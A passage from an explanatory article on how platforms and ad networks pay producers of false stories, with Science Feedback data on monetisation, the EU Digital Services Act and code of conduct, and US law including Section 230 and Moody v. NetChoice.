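Now that Meta has ended fact-checking in the US, American hoaxes no longer get the label that triggered its payment ban. Silverman spoke to a woman whose page had spread a false story about bounties for reporting immigrants. The page had so many penalties that it couldn't earn money, and she called the end of fact-checking "great information". Silverman also found 95 pages that regularly posted invented headlines and had 7.7 million followers between them. After he asked about them, Meta removed 81 because they used fake accounts or pretended to be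 American. It didn't say whether any had been earning money from its scheme.

### Adverts on unreliable websites

Platforms also control much of the advertising on other people's websites. In November 2016, Google and Facebook both said they would keep fake news sites out of their advertising networks, in direct response to the business in Veles.

The refusals have only partly worked. Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* compares how many low- and high-credibility European sources earned money from advertising or platform payments.

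| | Low credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Websites carrying Google display adverts | 48.1% | 79.2% |
| Eligible YouTube channels earning money | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| Eligible Facebook pages earning money | 41.7% | 68.3% |

Unreliable sources are less likely to earn money, but about half still do. Some of the gap may be because fewer of them apply, so the table doesn't measure how many the companies turned away. A source can also have low credibility without breaking the companies' rules, so not every unreliable source that earns money is a failure of enforcement.

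Advertisers could themselves refuse to appear on such sites, but people who place adverts told Science Feedback that most advertisers rely on the platforms' default settings. An advertiser that reaches millions of people through an automatic system may not know which sites carried its adverts.

Hoax sites seem to have become less profitable for a different reason. Silverman notes that Facebook has made links less visible, which reduces traffic to every website, including honest ones. Jestin Coler, an American who ran a network of hoax sites until several years ago, said he had earned five figures a month. The operators of SpaceXMania, a site that published invented stories about celebrities, told Silverman they made between $500 and $1,500 a month from adverts. Both figures come from the operators, whose businesses may have differed in size. Direct payment for posts could replace the lost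 income.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must explain the main factors in their ranking and offer at least one feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. Each year they must also assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and public health. The assessment must cover how their ranking adds to these risks and how people manipulate the service, for example with fake accounts. The platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, such as changing the ranking. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

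The act doesn't prohibit clickbait, and a false story is illegal only if another law prohibits it. Platforms also have wide freedom to decide which steps are reasonable. The right to a feed without profiling may do little to reduce fake news, because the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment contained more posts from untrustworthy sources than the ranked ones.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor public database of adverts and obstacles to researchers' access to data. It wasn't about ranking, though researchers need that data to find out what a ranking does.

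Payments to producers may be easier to regulate than ranking, because they leave a record. The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation includes commitments to keep money from repeat spreaders of false content. But Science Feedback reports that Meta and Google have withdrawn from key measures of this kind and that X has left the code. Companies can withdraw because the code is voluntary, although the European Commission can consider the code when judging whether they have reduced their risks.

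Some payments may raise problems under other laws. What To Fix's *Meta Still Allows Accounts Affiliated with EU-Sanctioned FIMI Actors to Access Monetization* (2026) reports that accounts linked to pro-Russian influence operations still appeared to have access to Meta's payment tools after repeated warnings. EU sanctions generally prohibit giving money to listed people and organisations, whatever they post. However, access to the tools doesn't prove that Meta paid anyone, and an account holder linked to a listed organisation isn't necessarily listed.

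### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European duties. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects most false political speech from government penalties.

Victoire Rio, who now runs What To Fix, argues that payment should change this. In Landymore's account, she told ABC that Meta has a direct commercial relationship with the people it pays and is arguably liable for what they produce. But in 1998 a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that Section 230 protected AOL from a libel suit over Matt Drudge's online gossip column, even though AOL was paying him $3,000 a month. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, but it shows that payment alone may not be enough to make a platform liable.

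In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed, so the First Amendment limits the government's power to dictate how platforms rank posts. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, without any content standards, which might describe a feed ranked purely by engagement. A platform that also demotes clickbait and false stories would have a stronger claim to protection, so platforms have a legal reason to make these judgements, which they have often tried to avoid.
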